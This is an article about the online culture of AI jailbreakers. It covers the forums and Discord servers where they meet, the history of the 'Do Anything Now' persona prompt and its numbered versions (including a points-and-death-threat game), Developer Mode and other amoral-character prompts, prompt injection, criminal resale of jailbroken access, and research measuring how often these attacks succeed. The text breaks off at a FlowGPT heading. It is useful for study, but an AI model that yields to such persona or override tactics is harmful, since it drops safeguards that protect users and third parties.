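# The culture of online AI jailbreakers: shared prompts, status and the hacker ethic

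## Who jailbreaks chatbots and where they meet

AI jailbreaking means getting an AI model to produce something its maker trained or instructed it to refuse. It became a pastime within weeks of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and it now has its own forums, chat servers, games and minor celebrities. Most jailbreakers work only with words. When a chatbot refuses a request, they rewrite the request until the chatbot complies.

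The term "jailbreaking" comes from iPhone owners, who used it to mean removing Apple's restrictions so they could install software the company had not approved. Chatbot users borrowed it for getting around the restrictions AI companies put on chatbots, usually without altering any software.

### The basic terms

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok run on language models, which are programs that continue text. A developer trains a model on an enormous quantity of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts well what comes next. After this stage, the model will continue a request for a poison recipe about as readily as a request for a soup recipe. Developers therefore add safety training. They have people rate the model's answers, or show the model examples of good and bad ones, and adjust the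 parameters again so that it declines certain requests. A refusal is typically an apology and an offer to help with something else.

Many companies also run separate filters that check the model's inputs and outputs. These can be the harder obstacle. Pliny the Prompter, a well-known jailbreaker also known as Pliny the Liberator, told VentureBeat (2024) that the toughest chatbots included those whose filters wipe the whole conversation.

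A business that builds a product on someone else's model usually restricts it further with a system prompt, standing instructions that the user normally does not see. For example, a supermarket might put a cooking assistant on its website and use the system prompt to limit it to discussing food. A customer asks who will win the cup final, and the bot declines to answer. The customer then asks for a match-day menu with one dish per player and a note on each player's form, and the bot is soon discussing football. This is a jailbreak, though a weak one, and the customer did it without breaking into the supermarket's computers.

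Prompt injection is a different trick, although people often confuse the two. Suppose another customer asks the same bot to summarise a recipe from a food blog. The blog's owner has hidden a line in the page that instructs any AI reading it to recommend a certain brand of pan, and the bot includes the recommendation. Unlike the football fan, who got what they wanted, this customer has been shown an advertisement without knowing it, because a third party planted instructions in the material the model was reading. Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025), in *PrompTrend*, trace the weakness to the way models take in instructions and ordinary content as a single stream of text, which makes it hard to tell an authorised command from a planted one. On their account, role-play jailbreaks instead exploit the model's tendency to stay consistent with a story once the conversation has started one.

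People in the scene use these terms more loosely. Pliny listed jailbreaks, system prompt leaks and prompt injections together as personal strengths, and many jailbreakers do all three.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Anyone with a copy can write their own system prompt and, with some skill, retrain the model not to refuse, and the developer cannot take the copy back. People do write jailbreaks for open-weight models, but these models are at the edge of the subject because the culture is shaped by a contest between users who find jailbreaks and a company that patches them, which requires the company to still control the model.

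### The venues

Jailbreakers post prompts publicly on Reddit, which is divided into single-subject forums called subreddits. Members post, comment and vote, and the votes help decide what a newcomer sees first. In 2023 even the general forum r/ChatGPT, with 2.3 million accounts, had a "Jailbreak" label for such posts. Another forum, r/ChatGPTJailbreak, was devoted entirely to jailbreaking. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an early large study of the prompts in circulation, reported that it had 13,500 accounts. It had more than 229,000 when Reddit closed it on 18 December 2025, according to PiunikaWeb (2025), about a seventeenfold increase in roughly two years.

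Forum membership is a poor measure of how many people write jailbreaks. In the 2023 data, Shen and colleagues found prompts from 183 accounts on r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a little over 1% of its members. Their software recognised only prompts in a standard layout, so the true number was probably higher, but most members must have been reading, copying and voting, or had stopped visiting after they joined.

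Discord is a chat service divided into servers, each with its own channels. People join a server through an invitation link. The big servers are best described as semi-private, because they share their links freely and almost anyone can join, but an ordinary web search will not show members' messages. The format suits trial and error. Someone posts a prompt that partly works, others try it on their own accounts, and there may be a better version within the hour.

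The best-known server is BASI, which Pliny started in May 2023. The name refers to "Benevolent ASI" (artificial superintelligence), a hypothetical AI far more capable than people. Pliny told VentureBeat that the server began with a handful of Twitter friends who challenged one another to extract the hidden instructions of custom chatbots and made up attack games for each other. Discord's directory listed 53,359 members in mid-May 2026, about 6,000 of them online, so the published figures of 20,000 and 40,000 are too low for its present size. Discord warns that its counts are approximate and may be a week old.

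Other servers are smaller. TECH HAUS, which advertises both breaking models and defending them, had 13,863 members in the same May directory and 16,169 by August, on Discord's count. The Guardian reported in April 2026 that David McCarthy's jailbreaking server had almost 9,000. Adding the three servers' totals could count some people more than once, since a keen jailbreaker can easily belong to all of them.

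Jailbreakers use X, formerly Twitter, to announce that they have got through a new model, often with a screenshot. Their posts reach people who would never join a server, and they also attract recruits, such as the friends who started BASI with Pliny after coming across Pliny's early posts. Jailbreakers archive prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Its repositories are public folders that others can copy, rate and add to, and a prompt can stay in one long after the original conversation has scrolled out of sight. Dedicated prompt websites have served the same purpose for people who do not use GitHub.

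### Where new jailbreaks turn up

Gasmi and colleagues tried to measure how much each of these places contributes. Between January and May 2025, they ran automated agents that checked Reddit, Discord, GitHub, X and some security forums every hour. They filtered posts using 127 telltale terms, then used a language model to judge whether the remaining posts described a real weakness. This produced 352 candidates. The researchers could read 312 of the files, and merging near-duplicates left 198 distinct prompts. They tested 71 altered versions of each prompt on nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and counted an attempt as a success if the model produced harmful content.

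| Where the agents found the prompt | Prompts | Share | Successful attempts | Commonest type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | 85 | 42.9% | 2.8% | Psychological (52%) |
| Reddit | 62 | 31.3% | 2.1% | Role-play (48%) |
| GitHub | 36 | 18.2% | 1.3% | Technical (67%) |
| Security forums | 15 | 7.6% | 1.7% | Mixed (41%) |

"Psychological" prompts manipulate a model with emotional appeals, false authority or a sense of crisis, much as a con artist manipulates a person. "Technical" prompts disguise the request, for instance by encoding it. The two types suit different venues because persuasion improves with conversation, while an encoding scheme can be stored as a file.

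The paper also reports that Discord accounts for 42.9% of "first-seen" jailbreaks and that they migrate from there to slower platforms. The study's design can't fully support these claims, because the agents recorded where they came across a prompt, in what the researchers call a snapshot, and the researchers had not yet tracked prompts from site to site. Elsewhere, the paper describes Reddit as the place where people first discover jailbreaks and Discord as the place where they test and refine them.

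The results also depend on which forums were searched. On Reddit the agents monitored r/ChatGPT, r/PromptEngineering and r/LocalLLaMA. The paper does not name r/ChatGPTJailbreak, the obvious place to look, and including it might well have changed the order. X was on the list of monitored platforms but has no row in the results, and the whole collection covers only public forums in English. The figures also count "vulnerabilities", which include prompt injection as well as jailbreaks. They are still useful because they show that, in one small collection from public sites, Discord supplied more vulnerabilities than any other source and its prompts worked somewhat more often.

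No prompt scored above 47 on the researchers' own 100-point risk scale. They suspect the serious material stays in private or criminal circles, which is plausible, but they did not study those circles.

### The people

Most jailbreakers are casual users. Across all the sites that Shen and colleagues studied, 632 of the 803 accounts that had shared a jailbreak (79%) had done so only once. Another 28 accounts kept sharing them for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. Fortune (2023) found that the early jailbreakers included university professors and tech workers as well as large numbers of anonymous Reddit users.

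Some writers of adult fiction jailbreak chatbots to get help with sex scenes. OpenAI's 2023 usage policy prohibited pornography, so these writers had reason to look for the same prompts as other users. None of the membership counts list them separately, so their number is unknown. They also shared forums with people whose material involved real people. The Star (2025), reporting on a WIRED investigation, described how users of the subreddit that Reddit later closed traded ways to get Gemini to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis.

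The chatbot's refusal itself attracts hobbyists. Alex Albert, who ran a website of jailbreak prompts in 2023, compared a successful jailbreak to unlocking the next level of a video game. Hobbyists, or at least the persistent ones, write most of the prompts that casual users copy. They also run servers and keep collections of prompts.

AI companies pay some jailbreakers for red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, usually so that someone can fix them. In 2024 Pliny was doing contract work that included red teaming, while also publishing jailbreaks on X and running BASI. That September, LMSYS's *RedTeam Arena* (2024) announced a public game, built with Pliny and the BASI community, in which players try to make a model say a target "bad word" and compete for places on a leaderboard. Thousands of people were already playing. Their attempts also produced research data,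 which the organisers planned to publish after a short delay so that they could tell developers about the weaknesses first.

Criminals want the output, have little reason to care about the puzzle, and can buy access instead of learning to jailbreak. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd, August 2026) describes Kriminal.ai, a subscription chatbot that advertises to cybercriminals and lists five price tiers on a page that Google indexes. Researchers at the security firm ThreatDown concluded that it resells jailbroken access to Grok. A month later, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) described Luciferus, another subscription service, sold on a hacking forum. The security company Sophos found that Luciferus could generate malware. Kriminal.ai depends on somebody's jailbreak, so the trade is not entirely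 separate from the hobby, but its customers don't need to visit BASI or write the kind of prompts shared there.

These categories describe what people do, and the same person may fit several of them. A member of r/ChatGPTJailbreak in 2024 could copy a prompt to finish a story, improve the prompt, post the new version and later apply for paid testing work. The member had no way of knowing whether someone who downloaded the new version was a bored student or a fraudster.

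### An outline, 2022 to 2026

In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Reddit users were sharing DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a prompt that asks the chatbot to play a character free of its rules. Albert opened his website, Jailbreak Chat, early in 2023. Its updates stopped after May, the month Pliny founded BASI. On 13 May 2024 OpenAI launched GPT-4o, and Pliny posted a working jailbreak on X about four hours later. RedTeam Arena followed in September. Gasmi and colleagues sampled the first half of 2025. r/ChatGPTJailbreak closed that December, and PiunikaWeb reported that many of its users moved to Discord. X was then preparing terms of service that forbid jailbreaking, which took effect on 15 January 2026. BASI had passed 53,000 members by May 2026. The reports on Kriminal.ai and Luciferus, whose subscribers pay to avoid having to jailbreak a chatbot, came out in August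 and September.

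## The DAN prompt, its variants and the characters that followed

A Reddit user invented DAN, the "Do Anything Now" character, in December 2022. It became the best-known persona prompt, a type of prompt that tells a model to play a character supposedly free of the model's rules. Other users rewrote DAN for most of the following year, and many of the characters they invented afterwards borrow from it.

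People were jailbreaking ChatGPT before DAN. Less than a week after the chatbot's release, Willison (2022) wrote in *A new AI game* about asking it for ideas for crimes. In another early method, described in Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies*, ChatGPT played a "superintelligent AI" that was helping a villain. DAN added a memorable name and a prompt that people could reuse with almost any question.

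### The first post

DAN's inventor was a 22-year-old student who posted as u/walkerspider and gave reporters only a first name, Walker. According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023), Walker got the idea from a Reddit forum where people were swapping ways to make ChatGPT do impressions. They had it pose as a computer terminal, or as a teenage "mean girl" giving her views on Israel and the Palestinians. Others were making deliberately "evil" versions of the chatbot. In an interview for Getahun's *Breaking ChatGPT* (2023), Walker described DAN as neutral by comparison. He tested wordings for about an hour and a half, then posted the result on r/ChatGPT as "DAN is my new friend", and it rose to the top of the forum.

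In a short prompt, Walker gave the character a name, a backstory in which DAN had escaped the rules that bind other AIs, and abilities that ChatGPT lacked, such as telling the time. He told DAN never to reply that something was impossible, and warned that he would type "Stay in character!" if it broke character. ChatGPT had to answer each question twice, once as itself and once as DAN. The paired answers made good screenshots because they showed the refusal and the forbidden reply together.

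DAN blamed the CIA for killing President Kennedy and predicted, to the minute, when AI would escape human control. It also called its thoughts on Hitler "complex and multifaceted". Walker had allowed the character to present unverified information, so it made things up where ChatGPT would have declined to answer, although it had no more information than ChatGPT did.

Sources disagree over who created DAN first. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN* credits another Reddit user, u/Seabout, with the first guide to making a DAN, posted on 15 December 2022. Walker has the better claim, because Seabout's version was titled "The Human version of DAN", which makes little sense unless readers already knew another version. There is also weaker evidence in Slashdot, which quoted the games site Kotaku on the exchange in which Walker discovered the trick. DAN gives the date there as 14 December, but the same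 account treats that date as the chatbot's mistake.

### The numbered versions

Within days, some users found that the prompt had stopped working. ChatGPT would play DAN but still refuse certain questions, including some about covid-19, and telling it to stay in character no longer helped. Users reworded the prompt until it worked again and numbered their revisions like software releases.

| Version | Posted | Maker | What was new |
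|---|---|---|---|
| Original DAN | Mid-December 2022 | u/walkerspider | The character and the double answer |
| "Human" DAN | 15 December 2022 | u/Seabout | DAN tries to pass for a human being |
| DAN 2.0 | 16 December 2022 | u/AfSchool | Repairs to the original |
| DAN 2.5 | Soon afterwards | u/sinwarrior | Fewer words that seemed to set off refusals |
| DAN 3.0 | 9 January 2023 | David Blunk | Another rewording, as OpenAI tightened its restrictions |
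| DAN 5.0 | 4 February 2023 | u/SessionGloomy | Points, and a threat of death |
| DAN 6.0 | 7 February 2023 | A Reddit user | A quick successor to 5.0 |
| SAM | 7 February 2023 | A Reddit user | "Simple DAN" |
| DAN Heavy | Spring 2023 | u/SessionGloomy | A longer list of forbidden excuses |

The maker of version 2.5 had noticed that ChatGPT was more likely to drop the character if the prompt contained a word such as "inappropriate". Know Your Meme also observed that the makers' tone hardened with each revision, as they gave the chatbot more orders.

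In DAN 5.0, SessionGloomy turned the conversation into a game. DAN started with 35 "tokens", meaning points, and lost four each time it refused a question. At zero, the character would "cease to exist". No program kept score, so users typed each new total into the chat themselves, and they had no power to delete the model. One user set DAN a puzzle in which the only way to save a city from a nuclear explosion was to abolish ChatGPT's content policies. The chatbot refused, the user announced that it was down to 31 tokens, and DAN then chose to save the city.

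Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told The Washington Post that the chatbot was only predicting which words were likely to come next. Characters in stories usually give in to death threats. ChatGPT had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it produced the same frightened compliance.

DAN 5.0 didn't work for long either. Vice tried the prompts that February and could still get ChatGPT to play DAN. But when its reporter asked for the worst word DAN knew, and then for a government secret, the chatbot declined both "even as DAN". The model played the character but still followed its rules, a distinction researchers were still working on three years later.

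### How the press reported it

Walker's post had been popular on Reddit but almost unknown elsewhere. DAN 5.0 arrived when far more people had heard of ChatGPT, and it had a better story. Justine Moore's tweet about it got almost 7,300 likes in a day. CNBC covered it within the week, and other outlets followed.

Much of the coverage described DAN as a second personality. Tangermann called it a "Deranged Alter Ego" in *Devious Hack Unlocks Deranged Alter Ego of ChatGPT*, the Post called it an "evil twin", and Know Your Meme compared it to Mr Hyde. Kotaku described the successive versions of DAN as a string of deaths, five of them by 7 February, each followed by a new incarnation.

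Some press coverage of DAN was inaccurate or lacked context. Security Today's *See How Reddit Users Have Unlocked the Dark Side of ChatGPT* (2023), relaying CNBC's story, said that users "must" threaten DAN with death. Walker's original contained no such threat. Several outlets also repeated a line in which DAN endorsed violence and discrimination. Getahun explained that someone had asked DAN to say something that would break OpenAI's guidelines. The chatbot should still have refused, but its answer is poor evidence of what DAN would say without such a request.

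The coverage gave DAN's makers an audience well beyond r/ChatGPT. SessionGloomy told Getahun that part of the fun was seeing how popular the post would be compared with posts by "the other DAN makers".

### How a shared prompt changes

Typically, someone posts a jailbreak prompt on a forum with a screenshot. Other users try it and report in the comments whether it works, and the maker or a stranger fixes whatever seems to have failed. When users find or suspect that the model's developer has blocked the prompt, they try new wordings and copy the one that works to other forums and websites. Most copies differ only in the question at the end.

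The DAN texts still show traces of this process. In early versions, users asked ChatGPT to "pretend" to be DAN. By February 2023 they had concluded that pretending was no longer enough, and in a later opening they told it to "immerse" itself in the role. Someone also changed SessionGloomy's points game, raising the penalty for a refusal and adding a reward. In a typical DAN text from 2023, reproduced by Shen and colleagues, DAN starts with 10 points, loses five for a refusal and earns five for an answer in character.

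Users could rarely be sure why a prompt had failed. OpenAI declined to comment on DAN, although its technology chief, Mira Murati, had said in December that it was updating ChatGPT's model weekly. Chatbots also vary their answers, so the same prompt can work and then fail minutes later even if the model hasn't changed. By 6 February, people on r/ChatGPT were wondering whether OpenAI had trained the model to ignore the name "DAN" and whether they should rename the character, as some users already had.

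Voting sped up the selection. Visitors to Jailbreak Chat, Alex Albert's prompt website, voted prompts up if they worked and down if they failed, and the site listed the highest scorers first. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) reports that "Dev Mode v2" led the list on 9 June 2023. The prompt ended with a blank for the user's question, so a visitor needed no skill to use it. The ranking also favoured prompts that were already popular, because newcomers tried the top of the list first.

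*Don't Listen To Me* (2024) reports that 41 participants in the "expert" groups (95.3%) imitated existing jailbreaks to some degree when they tried to write their own. They often reused the names, including DAN and AntiGPT. Some novices came up with similar strategies without deliberately copying, so a resemblance between two prompts doesn't prove that one was copied from the other.

Jailbreak prompts mostly changed gradually. Piet and colleagues trained a program to detect jailbreaks using prompts from one month in 2023, then tested it on prompts from later months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. When the program was retrained every week on its own predictions, it kept up almost perfectly, which would have been impossible if each month's prompts had been entirely new. However, the test leans towards familiar prompts because the researchers had no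 record of what most users typed and partly reconstructed the year's traffic from votes on Jailbreak Chat.

### Fifteen thousand prompts

Shen and colleagues compiled the most complete record of this period, collecting prompts from December 2022 to December 2023 and publishing the final version of their study in 2024. They gathered 15,140 prompts from 14 sources: three subreddits, six Discord servers, three websites and two existing datasets. Users had marked 1,405 of these prompts, or 9.3%, as jailbreaks. FlowGPT, a site where people share prompts of every kind, supplied 405 of the jailbreaks, more than any other source.

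The researchers mostly relied on users' judgment of what counted as a jailbreak. As a check, three people independently labelled a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly. This suggests the category is clear, but it doesn't measure how often the users were wrong. Piet and colleagues later found the labels inaccurate and redid them by hand before using the data.

#### Sorting prompts by spelling

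Shen and colleagues looked for families of related prompts by measuring the Levenshtein distance between every pair of jailbreaks. This is the smallest number of characters that must be added, removed or replaced to turn one text into the other.

Two harmless phrases show how it works. To get from "do anything now" to "do everything now", replace the "an" of "anything" with "ev" and then insert "er". That makes four changes, two replacements and two insertions. The longer phrase has 17 characters, counting spaces, so:

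similarity = 1 − 4/17 ≈ 0.76

Identical texts score 1. The researchers linked two prompts if their similarity was above 0.5, so these phrases would be linked. The paper names the measure but does not give its formula, which usually divides by the length of the longer text. Another common version gives 0.81 for the same pair, which is also well above 0.5.

The measure doesn't account for meaning. "Do nothing now" is two changes away from "do anything now" and scores 0.87, although it is close to the opposite instruction. "Act without limits" means much the same as "do anything now" but scores far below 0.5. The method is good at finding edited copies, but it will miss a jailbreak that someone has rewritten in different words.

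The 1,405 prompts form 986,310 possible pairs, of which about 4,500 (0.457%) passed the threshold. The researchers then used the Louvain algorithm, which looks for groups whose members have more links with each other than expected by chance, and found 131 groups. Three other algorithms found between 127 and 140, so the choice of algorithm made little difference, though a different threshold might have changed the result more.

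The "communities" that Shen and colleagues describe are clusters of texts, so one cluster can include prompts by strangers, and one person's prompts can be in several clusters. Two prompts in a cluster may barely resemble each other, as long as a chain of intermediate versions connects them. This way of grouping suits a text like DAN, which people changed a little at a time.

#### How far the prompts spread

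About nine in ten clusters had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small clusters appeared in two sources, involved two accounts and lasted 42 days. The larger ones averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people spread a prompt more widely once they know it works. This is probably true, but part of the difference in duration comes from measuring it from a cluster's first prompt to its last. A cluster with 40 prompts has more chances to include very early and very late ones than a cluster with three.

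Prompts usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first, and reached websites 23 days later on average. One cluster, "Anarchy", took 109 days to get from Discord to websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, and some posters asked others to keep it off public platforms so that it would escape notice. In September 2023, websites became the main source, and they went on to supply about three-quarters of the jailbreaks. Two of the later large clusters appeared only on FlowGPT.

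A small group did much of the refining. Most accounts shared a jailbreak only once, but the 28 long-term sharers together posted about 250, nearly a fifth of the collection. The busiest account, on Discord, posted 36 across three servers in 250 days and moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard as they came out.

In the study's data, DAN first appears on 8 January 2023, on r/ChatGPTPromptGenius, more than three weeks after Walker posted the original on r/ChatGPT. From that forum, the researchers collected only posts that had a "Jailbreak" or similar label and followed a standard layout, and the prompts they recovered begin in February. Walker probably posted before users commonly labelled and formatted prompts this way. The real delay before DAN reached the websites was therefore longer than the study could measure, and the same may be true of other early prompts.

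The basic DAN cluster ends on 11 October 2023. Shen and colleagues tentatively attribute this to OpenAI's patches, but their own tests don't fit that explanation very well.

#### Whether the prompts worked

The researchers took five prompts from each of the 11 largest clusters and combined them with 390 questions on subjects that OpenAI's policy restricted. They asked each question five times with each prompt, for a total of 107,250 attempts per model. With the prompts, the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT, answered 68.5% of the time. Without a jailbreak, it answered 41% of the time, mainly because it readily helped with subjects such as political lobbying and financial advice. The prompts made a much bigger difference for questions about illegal activity, where they raised the rate from 5.3% to 51.7%.

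Playing a character sometimes stopped ChatGPT from doing tasks it would otherwise do. It wrote a series of campaign emails when given no character, but refused when a prompt had cast it as a sexual companion, because writing emails was not the character's purpose.

The June version of GPT-3.5 was almost as easy to jailbreak as the March one, with a success rate of 67.1%. On the version released on 6 November, the rate fell to 10.3%. That version came out nearly four weeks after the last basic DAN prompt in the collection, so it cannot have ended the cluster. ChatGPT's website may have had other defences that these tests didn't capture, or users may have preferred newer characters. "DAN" was also one of the most distinctive words in two clusters that lasted longer, until 20 October and 29 November.

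The November model refused even to add 1 and 1 when the question came with one of the old prompts. OpenAI seems to have made it recognise the prompts themselves, whatever the user asked. If so, the defence gave people a reason to keep rewording them. Light changes to the most effective prompt raised its success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%.

The exact percentages deserve some caution because Shen and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each answer counted as a success. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the same kind of judging on 330 difficult cases, using a different model, and the judge identified none of the real successes. The November collapse is easier to trust because Shen and colleagues scored all three versions the same way, and the refusals to do simple sums also support it.

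### Twins, fake modes and amoral advisers

By the spring of 2023, DAN was one of several jailbreak characters. Vice had already encountered PACO, a "Personalized Assistant Computer Operations", and a character called Based. The distinctive words in Shen and colleagues' prompt clusters include AntiGPT, PersonGPT, BetterDAN, Lucy and "evil twin", as well as AIM and "Niccolo", which come from a prompt in which an amoral chatbot advises Niccolò Machiavelli.

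Most of these characters come with a story about why the rules don't apply to them. DAN has escaped its restrictions. In the "Developer Mode" prompts, OpenAI's engineers have supposedly switched the restrictions off for testing, and the chatbot doesn't know this because its training data ended too early. *Meet the Jailbreakers Hypnotizing ChatGPT Into Bomb-Building* (Pero) describes a prompt that invented an illness, "Neurosemantic Invertitis", which forced the patient to reply with the opposite emotion. *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) describes TranslatorBot, which was supposedly only translating what somebody else had written. The "evil confidant" had no such story and was just presented as evil. It explained how to pick a lock while addressing the user as its accomplice.

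The stories grew longer. Prompts in DAN's basic cluster averaged 426 tokens, and those in the Developer Mode cluster averaged 934. (A token here is a chunk of text, often a short word or part of one, not one of DAN's points.) Jailbreaks as a whole averaged 555, about one and a half times the length of ordinary prompts. The extra length seems to have helped users little, since Shen and colleagues found only a weak link between length and success, which could easily have been chance. Some of the detail may have survived because people enjoyed it, or because nobody knew which sentences made the prompt work and so nobody dared to cut any.

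These texts can reasonably be called folklore. *Legends* (2020), a study that predates ChatGPT, used the word for well-known Reddit posts that users keep citing, and argued that such posts carry a group's beliefs and norms. Persona prompts are repeated and varied in the same way. Few people who pasted in a later version of DAN knew who had written it, but they knew the character and how to expect it to behave.

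The most common belief in these prompts is that the polite assistant is a mask, with a franker self held captive behind it. In the DAN prompt, the character has "broken free". Walker told The Washington Post that he hadn't wanted to turn ChatGPT evil, "just to say, like, 'Be your real self.'" DAN told users that it longed to be a real person and make its own choices. In February 2023 a Twitter user asked ChatGPT for a long, funny and profane rant against OpenAI for censoring it, then shared the result, which reads like a confession. In it, ChatGPT complained of wearing a straitjacket and being unable to show its true self.

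DAN's swagger comes from the prompt. The idea that DAN was there before safety training has some basis, since companies do add that training late in making a chatbot. But a model fresh from its first training can continue the words of a saint or a swindler equally easily.

Research on the inner workings of models also makes it seem less likely that the assistant is a mask over a captive character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how far a model's internal activity was from its usual state when it acts as a helpful assistant. In one conversation, the researchers told Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model, to play an information broker who arranges insider trading, and its activity moved well away from that state. When they then asked for ordinary explanations and instructions, its activity gradually moved back, although no one had told it to drop the part. This is thin evidence because it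 comes from a single conversation.

*Power at the Prompt* (2025), a master's dissertation at the University of Warwick, interprets DAN as a political act, an example of "counter-conduct", Michel Foucault's term for resistance from within a system using the system's own rules. OpenAI had built a chatbot that obeys instructions about what role to play, and Walker instructed it to play a rebel. The interpretation captures the joke in the prompt very well, but it is based on texts, and many of the people who pasted DAN into ChatGPT may have only wanted a rude answer.

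### The debt to role-play and fan fiction

DAN's makers used a form that already existed. Walker drew on a forum full of harmless impersonations, and players in role-playing games already tell each other to "stay in character". When Shen and colleagues mapped their whole collection of prompts by meaning, most of the jailbreaks fell near ordinary prompts about games, players and stories, which often also asked ChatGPT to play a fictional character. The researchers warned that a filter based on meaning would have trouble telling the two apart.

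The vocabulary also overlaps. One large cluster's distinctive words include "rpg", "player" and "char", a common abbreviation for "character" in role-play. FlowGPT's users also wrote jailbreaks for Pygmalion and Mythalion, open-weight models that hobbyists use for conversations with fictional characters. These users may have cared only about the character and used the jailbreak to stop the model from interrupting the scene.

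Other makers borrowed from existing fiction, as fan fiction writers do. One of the prompts Pero found was based on the Jedi mind trick from *Star Wars*. "Morty", presumably from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, is a distinctive word in the same cluster as "evil twin". The evil twin is an old device for letting a familiar character misbehave without spoiling the original, and the prompts that demand two answers, one proper and one outrageous, use it the same way.

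The people who wrote DAN prompts also treated the series as a shared story with sequels. SessionGloomy told Pero that making DAN Heavy was partly a way to "join the leagues" of DAN's creators. Each new version had to keep the character recognisable but change enough to justify a new number. This doesn't prove that the writers had written fan fiction before. Very few have given interviews, and those who did talked mainly about testing the chatbot's limits and having fun.

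### Persona prompts by 2026

DAN briefly became famous again in March 2024, when videos spread on TikTok of people talking to "Dan" through ChatGPT's voice feature, and often flirting with him. The character was foul-mouthed and charming, and Know Your Meme traced him back to DAN 5.0. His fans used him for conversation and had little need for the forbidden answers that Walker's version had promised.

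Researchers now use the original DAN prompt as a standard test. *Split Personality Training* (2026) calls it "an older jailbreak technique based on role-playing" and uses it alongside a newer method. *Objective Matters* (2026) includes it in a fixed set of five "low-effort" attacks. Researchers, including Piet and colleagues, also use old jailbreaks to train programs that detect new ones.

Huang and colleagues tried 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 models from the Llama and GPT families and found that success tended to fall with each generation. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, reports that stronger safeguards have pushed attackers towards increasingly complex jailbreaks. DAN-style prompts, which describe a rebellious chatbot in a paragraph, are among the simplest.

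Role-play has lasted better than DAN. It was still the most common type of attack that Gasmi and colleagues found on Reddit in early 2025. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) suggests one reason. These attacks use a model's ability to take on a role, which developers sometimes train on purpose. Customers want chatbots that can play a job interviewer or a character in a story, so a company can't stop these attacks by removing that ability.

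A character's effect is also hard to predict. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tested 15 role prompts that users had shared. Without a role, attacks succeeded 14% of the time. Depending on the role, that rate fell by as much as 10 percentage points or rose by as much as 50. In another test, giving Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from 2023, a conscientious personality made no difference to one automated attack but raised the success rate of another by 56 points. Results like these would help explain the old arguments in Reddit's comment sections, where one person insisted that a prompt worked and another said it had done nothing.

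Small open-weight models remain easy targets. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a role-play attack worked 86% of the time on Mistral-7B. The researchers also adjusted the internal activity of Falcon-Mamba-7B, another small model, as it read and wrote. Strengthening the pattern associated with refusing raised the number of answers that opened with a refusal from 13 to 169 out of 200, but in 28 cases the model then slipped back into character and answered anyway. Weakening the character alone left the attack working 79.5% of the time. Doing both lowered the rate to 17.5%, though on Mistral-7B the same combination left it at 51%.

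## Public collections of jailbreak prompts

In early 2023, someone who wanted a working version of DAN might have had to search through two months of Reddit posts. A few jailbreakers therefore built collections where visitors could browse dozens of prompts and copy one in seconds. The best-known collections differ in who chooses the prompts and in how visitors can tell whether a prompt still works.

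### Jailbreak Chat

Alex Albert liked the prompts he found on Reddit's jailbreaking forums but thought the forums were a mess. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Why "Jailbreaking" ChatGPT is a public service*, a podcast interview from April 2023, he described a site where he collected prompts from Reddit and other sites, added his own, and gave each one a link and a quick way to copy it. He wanted people to build on the same texts instead of hunting for old posts. Metz reported that visitors could also submit prompts. Shen and colleagues collected 79 jailbreaks from the site, dated February to May 2023.

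Albert had planned a separate section for each chatbot but dropped the idea when he found that the same prompts worked on all of them with slight changes. Shen and colleagues' tests mostly support this finding. The most effective prompts, which users had written for ChatGPT, got answers at least 91% of the time from four other models. One of the four, Dolly, answered 86% of the questions without any jailbreak, so its result is weak evidence, but the prompts had more safety training to overcome in the other three.

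A jailbreak prompt could be more likely to fail on a new version of the same chatbot than on a rival company's model. Metz found that the "evil confidant" prompt, which worked on the original ChatGPT, worked only occasionally on GPT-4. Albert believed that OpenAI had been updating the older model about every two weeks and fixing some jailbreaks each time.

Voting was a slow way to remove a prompt that had stopped working from the site. Suppose a prompt has 900 upvotes and 100 downvotes when OpenAI blocks it. After 200 more visitors vote it down, it still has three upvotes for every downvote and may still rank above a new prompt that works.

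Albert also gave prompts a "jailbreak score". He wrote about 50 questions, ranging from requests for a swear word to requests for help with serious violence, and asked GPT-3.5 each question with each jailbreak attached. He then counted the answers that GPT-3.5 itself judged offensive in any way, so a rude joke counted as much as instructions for a weapon. He hadn't repeated the test on GPT-4 when he was interviewed a month after its release, so the scores were already out of date.

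Albert published the site's code on 20 April, according to the archive of his newsletter. This would have let other people run their own versions. In June he joined Anthropic. He told The Cognitive Revolution's *Claude Interpreter* in 2024 that his first title there was "prompt engineer and librarian", and that he had since moved on to building the team that works with outside developers. AI Engineer's speaker biography, *Alex Albert*, describes him as the head of Claude Relations. The website had no new prompts after May, and the timing suggests that the job ended his work on it.

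Albert announced two new prompts, AIM and Ucar, on 18 March 2023. In Shen and colleagues' data, people were still posting prompts from the cluster that includes both on 7 December, more than six months after Jailbreak Chat stopped updating.

### FlowGPT

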